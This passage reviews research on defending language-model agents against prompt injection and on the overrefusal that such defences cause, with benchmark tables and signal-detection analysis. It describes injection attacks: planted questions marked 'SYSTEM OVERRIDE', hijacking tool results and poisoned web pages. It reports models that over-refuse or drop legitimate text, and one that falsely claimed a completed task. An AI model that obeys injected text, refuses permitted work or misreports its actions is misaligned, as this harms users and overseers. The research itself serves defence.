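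The training could plausibly reduce suppression, the error in which a model drops text because it looks like an instruction. To get a training example right, the model has to keep the lower-ranking instruction and process it as text. In one test after training, the models were asked to translate a passage that contained a question. The untrained model answered the question, while the trained model translated it. A model trained this way might also be more likely to mention Priya's request in a summary, but nothing similar in the training would teach it to act on that request when the user has authorised it.

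Chen and colleagues measure conflict resistance as performance with a conflict divided by performance on the same kind of task without one. On four benchmarks, average resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. The ratio can be misleading on its own because it also rises if the model gets worse at tasks without a conflict. A model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without one has a resistance of 75%. If its score without a conflict fell to 60%, its resistance would rise to 100%, even though it handled no more conflicts than before.

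They therefore measured performance without conflicts separately. The average over eight benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma, which rules out a large general loss. Four of the eight test ordinary skills such as arithmetic and science, where a model trained to resist other people's instructions has little to refuse. The other four come from hierarchy benchmarks and are more relevant, but averaging them with the rest could hide a loss on particular tasks.

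Some of the resistance scores exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and conclude that training only on conflicts is not enough. Their results still make the case for anti-overrefusal data less clear, because average performance stayed fairly stable without it. The IH-Challenge ablation found that leaving out such data did more harm, but its harmless tests were rewritten to provoke refusals, and it used reinforcement learning on a different model. Running both training sets on one model with the same harmless tests would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

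### What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation can show that a component made a difference in a particular training run, but it is less good at showing why. Removing the anti-overrefusal tasks takes away both harmless requests and practice at solving tasks that an attacker has rewritten to be confusing. To separate these explanations, a developer could replace the tasks with the same number of ordinary harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate stayed low, the confusing rewrites would not have been essential.

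Bolliger and Jäger trained each version with a single random seed and ran no significance tests. The jump to 57.6% refusals is far too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but it could come from a training run that went wrong. Smaller differences are less certain. Testing on several hundred prompts can show that two trained models differ, but repeated training runs are needed to show that the difference comes from the training methods. The GPT-5-Mini ablation also reports one averaged result for each mix of tasks, without confidence intervals.

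The larger gap is that each version has only one measured operating point, a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so any conclusion about d′ relies on a theoretical assumption about the shape of the curve through that point. A developer could instead train several models on data with different shares of harmless tasks, perhaps 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and check whether their rates lie along the original model's curve or above it.

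Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of harmless text in the test. For conflicts involving tool output, Bolliger and Jäger's control replaces the injected document with an ordinary one, or with nothing. The model passes if it doesn't refuse, so it never has to find an instruction in the document and follow it at the user's request. IH-Challenge's harmless tests have the same gap, since their requests come directly from a user. A model could complete all of them and still ignore Priya. Testing for this would require pairs of documents that both contain instructions, one authorised by the user and one not, and scoring whether the model carried out the authorised one.

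## Diagnostic tests: what a resistant model does instead of obeying

Two defences for the open model Llama 3.1 8B stop nearly all hijacks in the same set of 1,168 tests. The model obeys the planted text in 0.7% of cases with Meta's released version of SecAlign, the preference-training method, and in 1.9% with DefensiveTokens, which puts five specially trained tokens at the start of the input. But it leaves the planted text out of its work in 26% of cases with SecAlign and 54% with DefensiveTokens, so someone translating documents would find far more gaps with DefensiveTokens.

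A model counts as resistant whether it treats the planted text as data, leaves it out, refuses the task or stops taking actions altogether. To tell these responses apart, an evaluator needs attack cases in which each one produces a different output, or benign cases in which the unwanted response counts as an error.

### Three responses to a planted question

The figures above come from SecFid, a benchmark built by Hermon and colleagues. It plants questions, like the one about Stanford University, in four kinds of task, and a model can answer them, treat them as data or ignore them. Two kinds ask the model to list or count things of some type, such as universities, and the planted question mentions one more. The other two ask it to translate or edit a whole document. For example, a passage about the UN's development goals contains the question "What is the name of a group of crows?" A correct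 Spanish translation includes the translated question. If the output contains the answer, "murder", the model has obeyed.

A program looks for the answer to the planted question. For lists and counts, it also checks whether the output includes the extra item. For translation and editing, it measures whether the output is closer to a reference that keeps the question or to one that omits it. On 99 translations, the program's labels agreed with a human's 90% of the time. Hermon and colleagues report no such check for editing.

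Here, security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore that text. A refusal or a garbled answer therefore doesn't lower fidelity, so readers also need to know the share of text the model kept. The table gives these rates for Llama 3.1 8B. ASIDE, like segment embeddings, changes the model's architecture to separate instructions from data.

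| Defence | Obeyed | Kept as data | Left out | Neither kept nor left out cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 8.0% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% | 13.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% |

Rows can add up to more than 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it. ASIDE had slightly higher fidelity than SecAlign (75% compared with 74%), but it kept the text far less often.

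### Repairing a hijack or suppressing the text

Hermon and colleagues then looked only at the 574 cases in which the undefended Llama had obeyed. SecAlign repaired 54% of these cases, meaning the model now handled the question as data, and suppressed the question in 37%. DefensiveTokens repaired 27% and suppressed the question in 60%.

Their totals also suggest that in the other 594 cases, where the undefended model was already safe, SecAlign left out the planted text about one-sixth of the time and DefensiveTokens close to half the time. Much of the text DefensiveTokens removed had therefore posed no danger to this model.

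The SecAlign model also left out the text more often in some tasks than in others: 12% of counting tasks, 18% of extraction tasks, 24% of translations and 54% of edits. A developer who tested it only on counting would have little warning of how often it leaves out text when editing a document.

### Whether security has to cost fidelity

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, and none did very well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. Adding SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% and lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Across Anthropic's Claude models, ordered from smallest to largest, security rose from 69% to 82% to 85%, while fidelity fell from 77% to 69% to 68%.

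This pattern describes the models tested and doesn't prove that a better combination of security and fidelity is impossible. Letting a model reason before it answers often improves security with almost no loss in average fidelity. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 went from 74.0% to 94.9% security, and its fidelity rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.6%. Greater wariness alone would probably lower fidelity.

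The average doesn't show that the kind of error changed, though. With the extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out the planted text less often in translation (4% instead of 19%) but more often in editing (41% instead of 23%), so the tradeoff is very different for the two tasks.

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 scenarios in which an agent reads planted text in a tool's output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack, with fidelity between 53% and 73%. The SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B resisted 98%, with a fidelity of 32%. Most of the loss in these agent tasks was there before the defence. Without SecAlign, the 70B model's fidelity was only 44%, and the smaller Llama's was 40.9%, compared with 37.3% with SecAlign. Hermon and colleagues nonetheless attribute the 70B model's low fidelity largely to SecAlign's filtering.

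The models also differ in how often they tell the user that they left out the planted text. Claude left it out in 118 scenarios and said so every time. The larger SecAlign model left it out in 172 and didn't say so in 122 of them. An omission does less harm when the assistant reports it, because the user can then ask for the missing text.

### Why fidelity is not quite a false-alarm rate

All the planted questions in SecFid are attack probes, not legitimate text, and two-thirds come with phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". A translator that leaves one out has made a translation error, but it has also resisted a hijack attempt. Combining the security score with the omission rate in the formula for d′ would therefore be a mistake, because both rates describe the same attack cases.

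Losing an attacker's sentence from a translation also usually does less harm than losing Priya's request from a summary. The omission rate on attack text doesn't measure how often a model would drop Priya's request, so it is only a rough guide to the false-alarm side of the τ* rule.

SecFid's closest measure to a false-alarm rate is how often models omit the 388 questions without attack phrases. Averaged over all 48 configurations, models omitted these questions 10.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% when the question came with an order to ignore earlier instructions. However, even a plain question about crows is out of place in a passage on development goals, so a model may treat an ordinary instruction in a manual differently.

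Hermon and colleagues fixed the wording of every probe in advance, so their security scores don't measure how a model would fare against an attacker who revises the text after seeing the model's replies. The researchers leave the effect of such attacks on fidelity to future work.

### Training a model to keep the text

Most defences train a model to prefer answering the user over obeying the injection. Hermon and colleagues added a second preference, for keeping the planted text over leaving it out. Their full ordering was:

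kept as data ≻ left out ≻ obeyed

The training started from the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B and used DPO on 2,894 pairs of better and worse answers from counting, extraction and translation tasks. About half the pairs came from reference answers. The rest used the model's own responses, which helped preserve its usual style where it already did the right thing.

Training excluded all the editing tasks. On these tasks, the rate of omitting planted text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, close to the undefended Llama's 16.1%. The undefended model obeyed the planted question in 55.3% of edits, compared with 0.7% for the newly trained model. On 141 held-out cases of the three familiar tasks, omissions fell from 25 to 13, and the model obeyed none of the planted questions.

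This is good evidence that a model can recover lost text without losing its resistance to the same kind of attack. Editing was a new task for the model, but the planted questions and attack phrases followed the same patterns as in training. Hermon and colleagues used one starting model and report no results for the new version on agent tasks. Preserving every sentence is right for a translator, but an assistant also has to decide which instructions to carry out, and the model doesn't practice that in this training.

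### Requests in the wrong place

A model may also ignore a request because of where it appears. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests this with prompts that contain two unrelated, harmless exam questions. The next table shows how often each model failed to give a usable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. StruQ is the supervised predecessor of SecAlign.

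| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The paper calls these failures refusals, but they include blank, incomplete and unreadable answers. Accuracy is a more direct measure of the loss. Llama 3 with StruQ got 60% of the first questions right and 5% of the second.

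The Llama results mix the effect of a question's position with the effect of the slot it was in. The first question was in the user's message, and the second was in the slot reserved for data. StruQ and SecAlign train a model not to take instructions from that slot, so a model that skipped the second question was partly doing what its developers intended. Skipping it was still an error, because the system message had asked the model to answer both questions.

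The Mistral prompts put both questions in the user's message, so they are a better test. One remaining weakness is that, according to the paper, the undefended models received each question on its own. Another experiment avoids this by giving the undefended and StruQ versions of Mistral the same 173 prompts, each with five questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

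The training data is a likely explanation. According to *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), the original SecAlign always added injections after the legitimate text. A model could therefore learn that whatever comes last is suspicious. The later recipe, SecAlign++, randomly places injections before or after the legitimate text to prevent this.

### Words that resemble an attack

The same heuristics study gives the models 113 harmless prompts containing three words common in attacks and asks whether each prompt is an injection, instead of having the models do the task. Training made false alarms more common in three of the four combinations of model and defence. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 prompts without a defence, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral wrongly flagged 3 without a defence, 17 with StruQ and none with SecAlign.

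The paper's headline claim, that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, is much stronger. That figure comes from Lakera Guard, a separate detector, which flagged 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words and 9.1% of a different set of ordinary prompts. Each prompt in the first set has three trigger words, and the two sets also differ in other ways.

Removing the trigger words from the same prompts gives a matched control. Without them, Lakera Guard's false alarm rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of the original gap had another cause. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, which is much stronger evidence that the words themselves mattered. The paper reports this comparison only for detectors. It also describes a control that inserts a neutral technical word of similar length, but gives no figures for it.

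### A model that stopped using tools

In 2026 an independent researcher trained several open models on pairs of their own responses to attacks. In each pair, one response resisted and the other called the tool the attacker wanted. Mistral-Nemo's resistance rose by 82 percentage points. The researcher then removed the injections from 89 prompts and ran the model again. It called a tool on 65 of these clean prompts before training and on only one after training.

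The test counted an attack as successful only if the model called the attacker's tool, and Mistral-Nemo had nearly stopped calling any tools. Searching its text for refusals could have missed this problem, because the model could skip a tool call without writing "I can't help with that".

Llama 3.1 8B passed the same check. Its resistance rose from 22.2% to 84.4%, and it acted on all 89 clean prompts before and after training. In the 90 attack cases, the trained model called the right tool for the user's task 73 times, refused 3 times and followed the attacker 14 times. On a separate set with different tools and attack techniques, its resistance rose by 37.5 points to 52.1%.

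These results make it unlikely that Llama improved by becoming more passive in general. But the clean-prompt check recorded only whether the model acted, not whether it completed the task correctly, and the prompts included no third-party instructions that the user wanted followed.

### Tasks left unfinished

Dhouib and colleagues tested that kind of instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to change an account password without asking for further help. A tool replies that it has emailed a verification code. The original model reads the email, enters the code and changes the password. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code, even though it has access to the inbox.

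Dhouib and colleagues give seven such examples for the open model Gemma 4 12B, four from existing benchmarks and three of their own. The model left four of the tasks unfinished when trained with SecAlign++, and all seven when trained with a supervised defence. Some failures were worse than asking for help. In one, the supervised model claimed to have changed the password without reading the code. Dhouib and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the failure rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

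The training may include much more practice at resisting hostile instructions in tool results than at following useful ones. A model can then learn to take facts from a tool result without acting on its guidance.

Broader benchmarks support this explanation. AgentDyn includes tasks that require an agent to follow helpful third-party instructions, so its clean score tests this skill fairly directly. AgentDojo has some similar cases. The table gives results for Gemma. RAISED is the defence that Dhouib and colleagues propose.

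| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, none | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
| AgentDojo, none | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

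Attack success is almost the same for SecAlign++ and RAISED, but on AgentDyn, SecAlign++'s completion rate for clean tasks was 16 points lower than the original model's. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, that loss is worthwhile only if a hijack is at least about 300 times as bad as an unfinished task. For RAISED, the threshold is about 33 times.

The problem barely appeared on five other tool-use benchmarks. SecAlign++ scored no more than one point below the original Gemma on any of them, and ten points above it on one. A model's ability to use tools is therefore not enough evidence that it will follow legitimate guidance from them.

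### Teaching the model to act as if the attack were absent

RAISED starts with a frozen copy of the model it will defend. This copy invents small tool-use tasks, writes the code for the tools, and tries to complete each task. Dhouib and colleagues keep 10,000 successful attempts. Many of the tasks require the model to act on something in a tool result, such as a correction in an error message or a step that it must finish first. In some, the helpful instruction is deliberately worded to sound like an attack.

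The frozen copy also writes injections for these tool results, without seeing the user's request. A second copy, the student, then trains on the saved attempts, with injections in about half of them. At each position i in the model's side of an attempt, qᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next token when there is no injection. The student's probabilities, p, depend on the history it sees, h′ᵢ, which may include one. Training minimises the sum over positions of

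D_KL(qᵢ ‖ p(· | h′ᵢ))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The student therefore learns to respond to an injected tool result as the original model would respond to the clean one. Because the legitimate guidance is in both versions, ignoring it increases the loss. Dhouib and colleagues call this method self-distillation.

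Dhouib and colleagues also measured drift, or how much training changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. They compared the next-token probabilities of the original Gemma with those of each trained version on 500 questions that involved no tools or attacks and that the original answered correctly. The average KL divergence was 0.044 after supervised training, 0.029 after DPO and 0.001 after self-distillation. The last result is partly expected, since self-distillation minimises the same quantity on its training examples. Drift is different from refusal, since a model may change its phrasing without becoming less useful, and they don't claim to have shown that drift caused the unfinished tasks.

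Their ablation gives better evidence about the cause. It compares DPO with self-distillation on the same data, and also changes the data while keeping the method fixed. These are the shares of clean AgentDyn tasks that Gemma completed:

| Training data | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| An existing set of tool-use conversations | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| Tasks the model generated itself | 55.6% | 60.0% |

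Both changes helped, and all four versions had attack success rates of about 2%. When Dhouib and colleagues kept self-distillation but stopped steering the generated tasks towards patterns such as legitimate guidance, completion fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. That is close to the 55.5% from training on the existing conversations, so the kind of task seems to matter more than who wrote it. The drop is only about as large as the variation between training runs, but there was a similar drop on AgentDojo, from 83.5% to 80.8%. As with the harmless tasks in the IH-Challenge ablation, training on the behaviour the developer wants to keep appears to help preserve it.

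Self-distillation can't correct the original model's mistakes, because the student learns to copy them. All the reported attacks were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but against most models and defences it had none to learn from. They draw no conclusion about robustness from those failed runs.

### Necessary and irrelevant instructions in one file

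A model can also fail by following every instruction it finds. The benchmark by Mavali and colleagues puts a necessary instruction next to an irrelevant one, so it measures both errors in the same tasks. They tested ten agents without added defences. The first column below covers only tasks that the agent could solve when given full instructions and in which it saw the necessary detail.

| Agent | Completed the task using the necessary instruction | Ignored the irrelevant one | Product of the two rates |
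|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at following necessary instructions, but it also carried out nearly three-quarters of the irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.7 followed fewer of the necessary instructions (77%) but ignored 94% of the irrelevant ones. A general reluctance to follow instructions in files can't fully explain this difference. If GPT-5.5 had ignored instructions at random until it also ignored 94% of the irrelevant ones, it would have followed far fewer than 77% of the necessary ones.

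These scores measure selectivity rather than security, but they show that an agent's success at the user's task is a poor indicator of whether it did only that task.

### Benign controls for each failure

The failures need different controls, and some common checks would miss them.

| Failure | Control that would catch it | Check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out text that looks like an instruction | Translate or edit ordinary documents containing commands, then look for each command in the output | Counting refusals |
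| Giving up on tools | Remove the injections from the attack cases and check for the right tool call | Questions that need no tools |
| Ignoring legitimate guidance | Set tasks that require following an instruction in a tool result | Tool tasks in which the user's request supplies all the guidance |
| Neglecting later requests | Put two questions in the user's message and test both orders | One question per prompt |
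| Reacting to trigger words | Compare the same request with a trigger word, a neutral word and neither | Harmless requests in ordinary wording |
| Losing other skills | Run tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Tool-use tasks alone |

The last row matters because checking only attack success and AgentDyn can miss damage to other skills. Dhouib and colleagues found that a longer run of SecAlign++ on another open model, Nemotron 3 Nano, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7% and left the model's score on clean AgentDyn tasks at 22.2%, but lowered its score on a test of short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

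A developer could build several of these controls from Priya's email. When the user asks only for a summary, the assistant passes if it mentions her request and doesn't move the meeting. When the user asks it to do what Priya needs, it passes if it moves the meeting and sends the agenda. The email is identical in both cases, so a model that has learned to respond the same way to every instruction in an email will fail at least one of them. The assistant's behavior in each case should also stay the same if the developer moves the email to the end of the inbox, or has Priya ask the user to "override" the old calendar entry instead of "replace" it.

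## Experiments that change prompts and settings without retraining

A developer can change how readily a model resists hijacking without retraining it, by rewriting the system prompt, changing a setting such as temperature, or adjusting the model's internal state as it processes text. These methods should change response bias more than sensitivity, because they leave the weights unchanged, and the weights hold what the model has learned about telling one kind of text from another. The methods also provide a useful baseline for training, since a developer who can get the same hit and false-alarm rates by adding a sentence to the system prompt has little reason to retrain.

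This expectation could still be wrong. For example, a prompt can give the model information it lacked, such as which text came from a stranger, or lead it to check a claim before acting. An internal adjustment can also make the model worse at reading.

### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. They wrote eight families of prompts, which told the model to prioritize answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, treating outside text as data, offering safe alternatives, or transforming text without obeying it. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague "refuse" prompt might say only "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." An explicit one described what to refuse, and the clearest kind added a fallback rule for uncertain cases. They wrote three wordings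 for each family at each level, for a total of 72 prompts.

Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three commercial models received a much smaller set. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

The criterion, c, averaged 0.553 under "answer" prompts and 0.302 under "refuse" prompts, and it was lower under "refuse" prompts in all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.37, this shift raises the hit rate from 74% to 81% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The fallback rules often said when to answer as well as when to refuse, so they would not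 necessarily have made models refuse more.

The next table shows how much each factor mattered, as a share of the variation that the other two factors leave unexplained. The shares in a column therefore don't add up to 100%.

| Factor | Variation in d′ | Variation in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91% | 94% |
| Prompt family | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of the prompt | 1% | 19% |

The prompts changed bias more than sensitivity, but the choice of model affected both far more than the prompt did. A better system prompt may not be enough to fix a model that refuses too much.

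Prompt family had a small effect on d′, which was 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under "clarify" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because responding to an unsafe request with a question counts as a miss. Under "clarify" prompts, the share of responses that asked for clarification rose from 32% to 47%.

The commercial models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth based their d′ and c on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. Eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were unsafe, so a different response to one unsafe request could change a model's hit rate by 12.5 points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 is the highest in the study, but it can't be compared directly with the 3.02 that Gemma 4 31B scored on the full set. The main result doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten open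 models, clarity accounted for 26% of the remaining variation in c and 0.2% of that in d′.

A small Llama model labelled every response without seeing the request. One person checked 105 of the labels, all on responses from the commercial models, and agreed with 68.6%. Two-thirds of the disagreements were about responses that the person considered safe help, such as declining a request and offering an alternative. The d′ analysis uses only whether a response was a refusal, and the published breakdown implies 87% to 90% agreement on that. But the analysis doesn't count safe help as refusal, so if a model declines to explain how to make a weapon and suggests a chemistry course, the response is scored as a miss.

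Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each model's ROC curve from its average d′, assuming equal spread, rather than measuring points along it. This matters little for the effect of clarity because the shift was small. For slopes between 0.6 and 1.5, a pure threshold shift of that size would change d′ by at most about 0.07.

### From harmful requests to hijack attempts

The requests used to calculate these d′ values contain no prompt injections, so the prompts about treating outside text as data were tested on requests with no outside text.

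The study included conflicts between instructions, from the IHEval benchmark, but only in a separate count of six kinds of response. Prompts about outside text raised the share of responses labelled as source isolation from 0.23% to 0.96%. That figure is a poor measure of resistance, because the judge gave this label only when a response explicitly treated some text as data. The judge would label an assistant compliant whether it silently ignored the stranger's email and wrote the summary or forwarded the tax documents.

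A general warning will probably make an assistant resist more instructions in emails, both hostile and legitimate. Some prompts may also help it tell the two apart, because the right response to an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user has authorised, and a prompt can supply some of that information. For example, Zheng and colleagues' prompt explaining the hierarchy raised their largest model's score on conflicts by much more than the figures for harmful requests would suggest. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their result extends to tool outputs and agents.

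### How far a safety prompt can push refusals

Some defences against jailbreaks shift the threshold for refusing much further. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them on six open models from 2024. Several work through prompts alone, for example by reminding the model to be responsible or showing it an example of a refusal. Self-Defend, which has the model check a request for harm before answering, was the most effective at blocking unsafe requests. The table combines the paper's results on XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts, counting only full refusals of safe prompts as false alarms.

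| Model | Unsafe prompts rejected | Safe prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.9% → 91.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 2.40 → 2.16 | 0.29 → −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.9% → 100% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.75 → 2.73 | 0.15 → −1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% → 98.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 3.10 → 3.12 | 0.11 → −0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% → 99.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 3.23 → 1.46 | 1.03 → −1.60 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 68.5% → 98.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.89 → 2.46 | 0.96 → −0.83 |
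| Qwen2 7B | 85.0% → 99.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 2.44 → 2.52 | 0.18 → −1.32 |

In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, d′ hardly changed, so the defence changed almost nothing but the refusal threshold. In the other three models, d′ fell. These estimates are rough, particularly for Mistral, which refused only one safe prompt in 250 before the defence, and for Gemma, whose perfect score had to be corrected.

Self-Defend harmed Mistral's performance on more than just prompts with alarming words. It raised Mistral's refusal rate on ordinary requests from the Open Assistant collection from 2% to 68% and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 55% to 1%.

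The same safety prompt can make one model refuse more and another refuse less. Self-Reminder, which tells the model to behave responsibly, lowered Qwen2's refusal rate on safe prompts from 8.0% to 2.4% and raised its acceptance rate on unsafe ones from 15.0% to 18.5%. On Llama, it increased refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the effects of several defences varied between models in this way, so a prompt tuned on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

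### Telling an agent to check its sources

A prompt can do more when the model can search for evidence. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for product recommendations. The agents searched a collection of 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 pages the researchers had added to promote brands that don't exist. Some versions backed the false claims with invented ratings, certificates and reviews. The pages contained no instructions to the agents, so the test measures whether agents believe false claims, not whether they can be hijacked.

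A prompt warning about poisoned evidence made all ten agents less likely to recommend a fake brand, averaged over the false claims' three levels of sophistication. Against the plainest claims, the warning reduced how often Kimi-K3 recommended a fake brand from 37.5% to 10.9% of the runs where it saw one. But GPT-5.6-sol's rate did not change at that level and rose slightly at the next.

Usefulness scores for answers on poisoned pages fell for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of this drop may reflect the removal of false recommendations rather than the usual tradeoff, because the judge did not know which brands were fake. Without the warning, every agent scored higher with poisoned pages than with clean ones, perhaps because the judge rewarded confident recommendations of products that didn't exist.

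Scores on clean pages are a better guide to false alarms. With the warning, these scores rose for four models, fell for five and stayed the same for one, and the average barely changed. The agents also explained better why the poisoned evidence was unreliable. These results suggest that the agents became somewhat better at telling poisoned evidence from reliable evidence, although a direct test would count how often they dismissed real but little-known brands.

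The extra work is a plausible reason for the gain. With the warning, agents got fresh evidence about the suspicious brand from an unpoisoned page in about 17% of runs, up from 2%, and used about a quarter more tokens. Similarly, an email assistant could look up whether Priya is a colleague, which would give it a better basis for deciding than a general suspicion of email.

Step-by-step reasoning also helped the two models on which Bi and colleagues tested it. With the warning in place, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed fake brands in 23.5% of exposed runs with reasoning and 43.3% without. Bi and colleagues give no matching comparison on clean pages. But in Hermon and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, reasoning raised security without lowering average fidelity, which suggests that the gain need not come from wariness.

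### Turning resistance up inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's internal state as it runs. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) compared the internal states of open models when they followed a planted instruction and when they resisted it. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with treating text as an instruction. When the defended model reads a tool result, the software subtracts a fixed multiple of this direction from the model's state at every token, in a few of its layers. The software does not try to detect attacks, so it subtracts the same amount whether the text is harmless or malicious.

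Adding the direction instead of subtracting it made models easier to hijack, as expected if it acts as a threshold control. Llama 3.1 8B followed 55.8% of planted instructions with the direction added, compared with 13.5% normally. The next table shows AgentDojo benchmark results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at increasing intervention strengths.

| Dose | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed, relative to no defence |
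|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| 8.06 | 8.5% | 82.0% |

The last column overstates how much task completion falls, because the model often writes unusual spaces and dashes that cause AgentDojo's checker to mark some correct answers wrong. In another run at the highest dose, correcting for this raised the completion rate from 85.2% to 94.4%. Russinovich could not apply the correction at the lower doses because he had not kept the transcripts.

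The tradeoff is sharper for Qwen3-30B. The last column of its table shows how many failed tasks one hijack must equal in harm to make the step up from the previous row worthwhile. It assumes that one task in 1,000 contains an attack.

| Dose | Attacks that succeeded | Benign completion | Hijack must be this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | – | – |
| 12 | 9.4% | down 5.4 points | 150 |
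| 14 | 3.3% | down 19.6 points | 2,300 |
| 16 | 1.1% | down 39.3 points | 8,900 |

Each further increase in the dose adds less security and loses more work, as happens near the top of an ROC curve. The figures are approximate. The benchmark has only 56 benign tasks, so the loss at a dose of 12 is three tasks. Some attacks at a dose of 16 might have succeeded if the model had not run out of tokens.

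Still, the adjustment can also make the model less competent, so a dose curve isn't an ROC curve for a fixed level of sensitivity. In two tests, random directions of the same size reduced gpt-oss-20b's completion of benign tasks more than the fitted direction did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's state at all, rather than from making it treat legitimate instructions as suspect. When Russinovich put ordinary test questions inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems as well as before, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points.

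The fitted direction nevertheless did much more than make the agents fail. If Qwen at a dose of 12 had given up on a random sixth of all tasks, enough to match the benign loss at 14, attackers would still have succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with 3.3% at 14. On GLM-4.5-Air, successful attacks fell from 22.2% to 5.6% with no net change in benign tasks completed. That is a gain at the operating point without retraining, although a test with 56 tasks could miss a benign loss of several percentage points.

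Russinovich tested several prompt defences on the same tasks, which gives a rare direct measure of how well prompts protect against injections. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, with the checker's errors corrected.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Marking tool results and saying not to obey them | 42.0% | 92.5% |
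| Repeating the user's request after the tool result | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| Reminding the model to ignore planted instructions | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

Each benign task accounts for nearly two points here, so the four defences reduced benign performance by about the same amount. CounterSteer stopped far more attacks than the prompts did, which is good evidence that it is better at this operating point. An undefended agent that abandoned 7.5% of its tasks at random would have been hijacked about 45% of the time. Marking tool results did little better than this. The reminder did clearly better, so it helped the model resist attacks rather than just fail more often.

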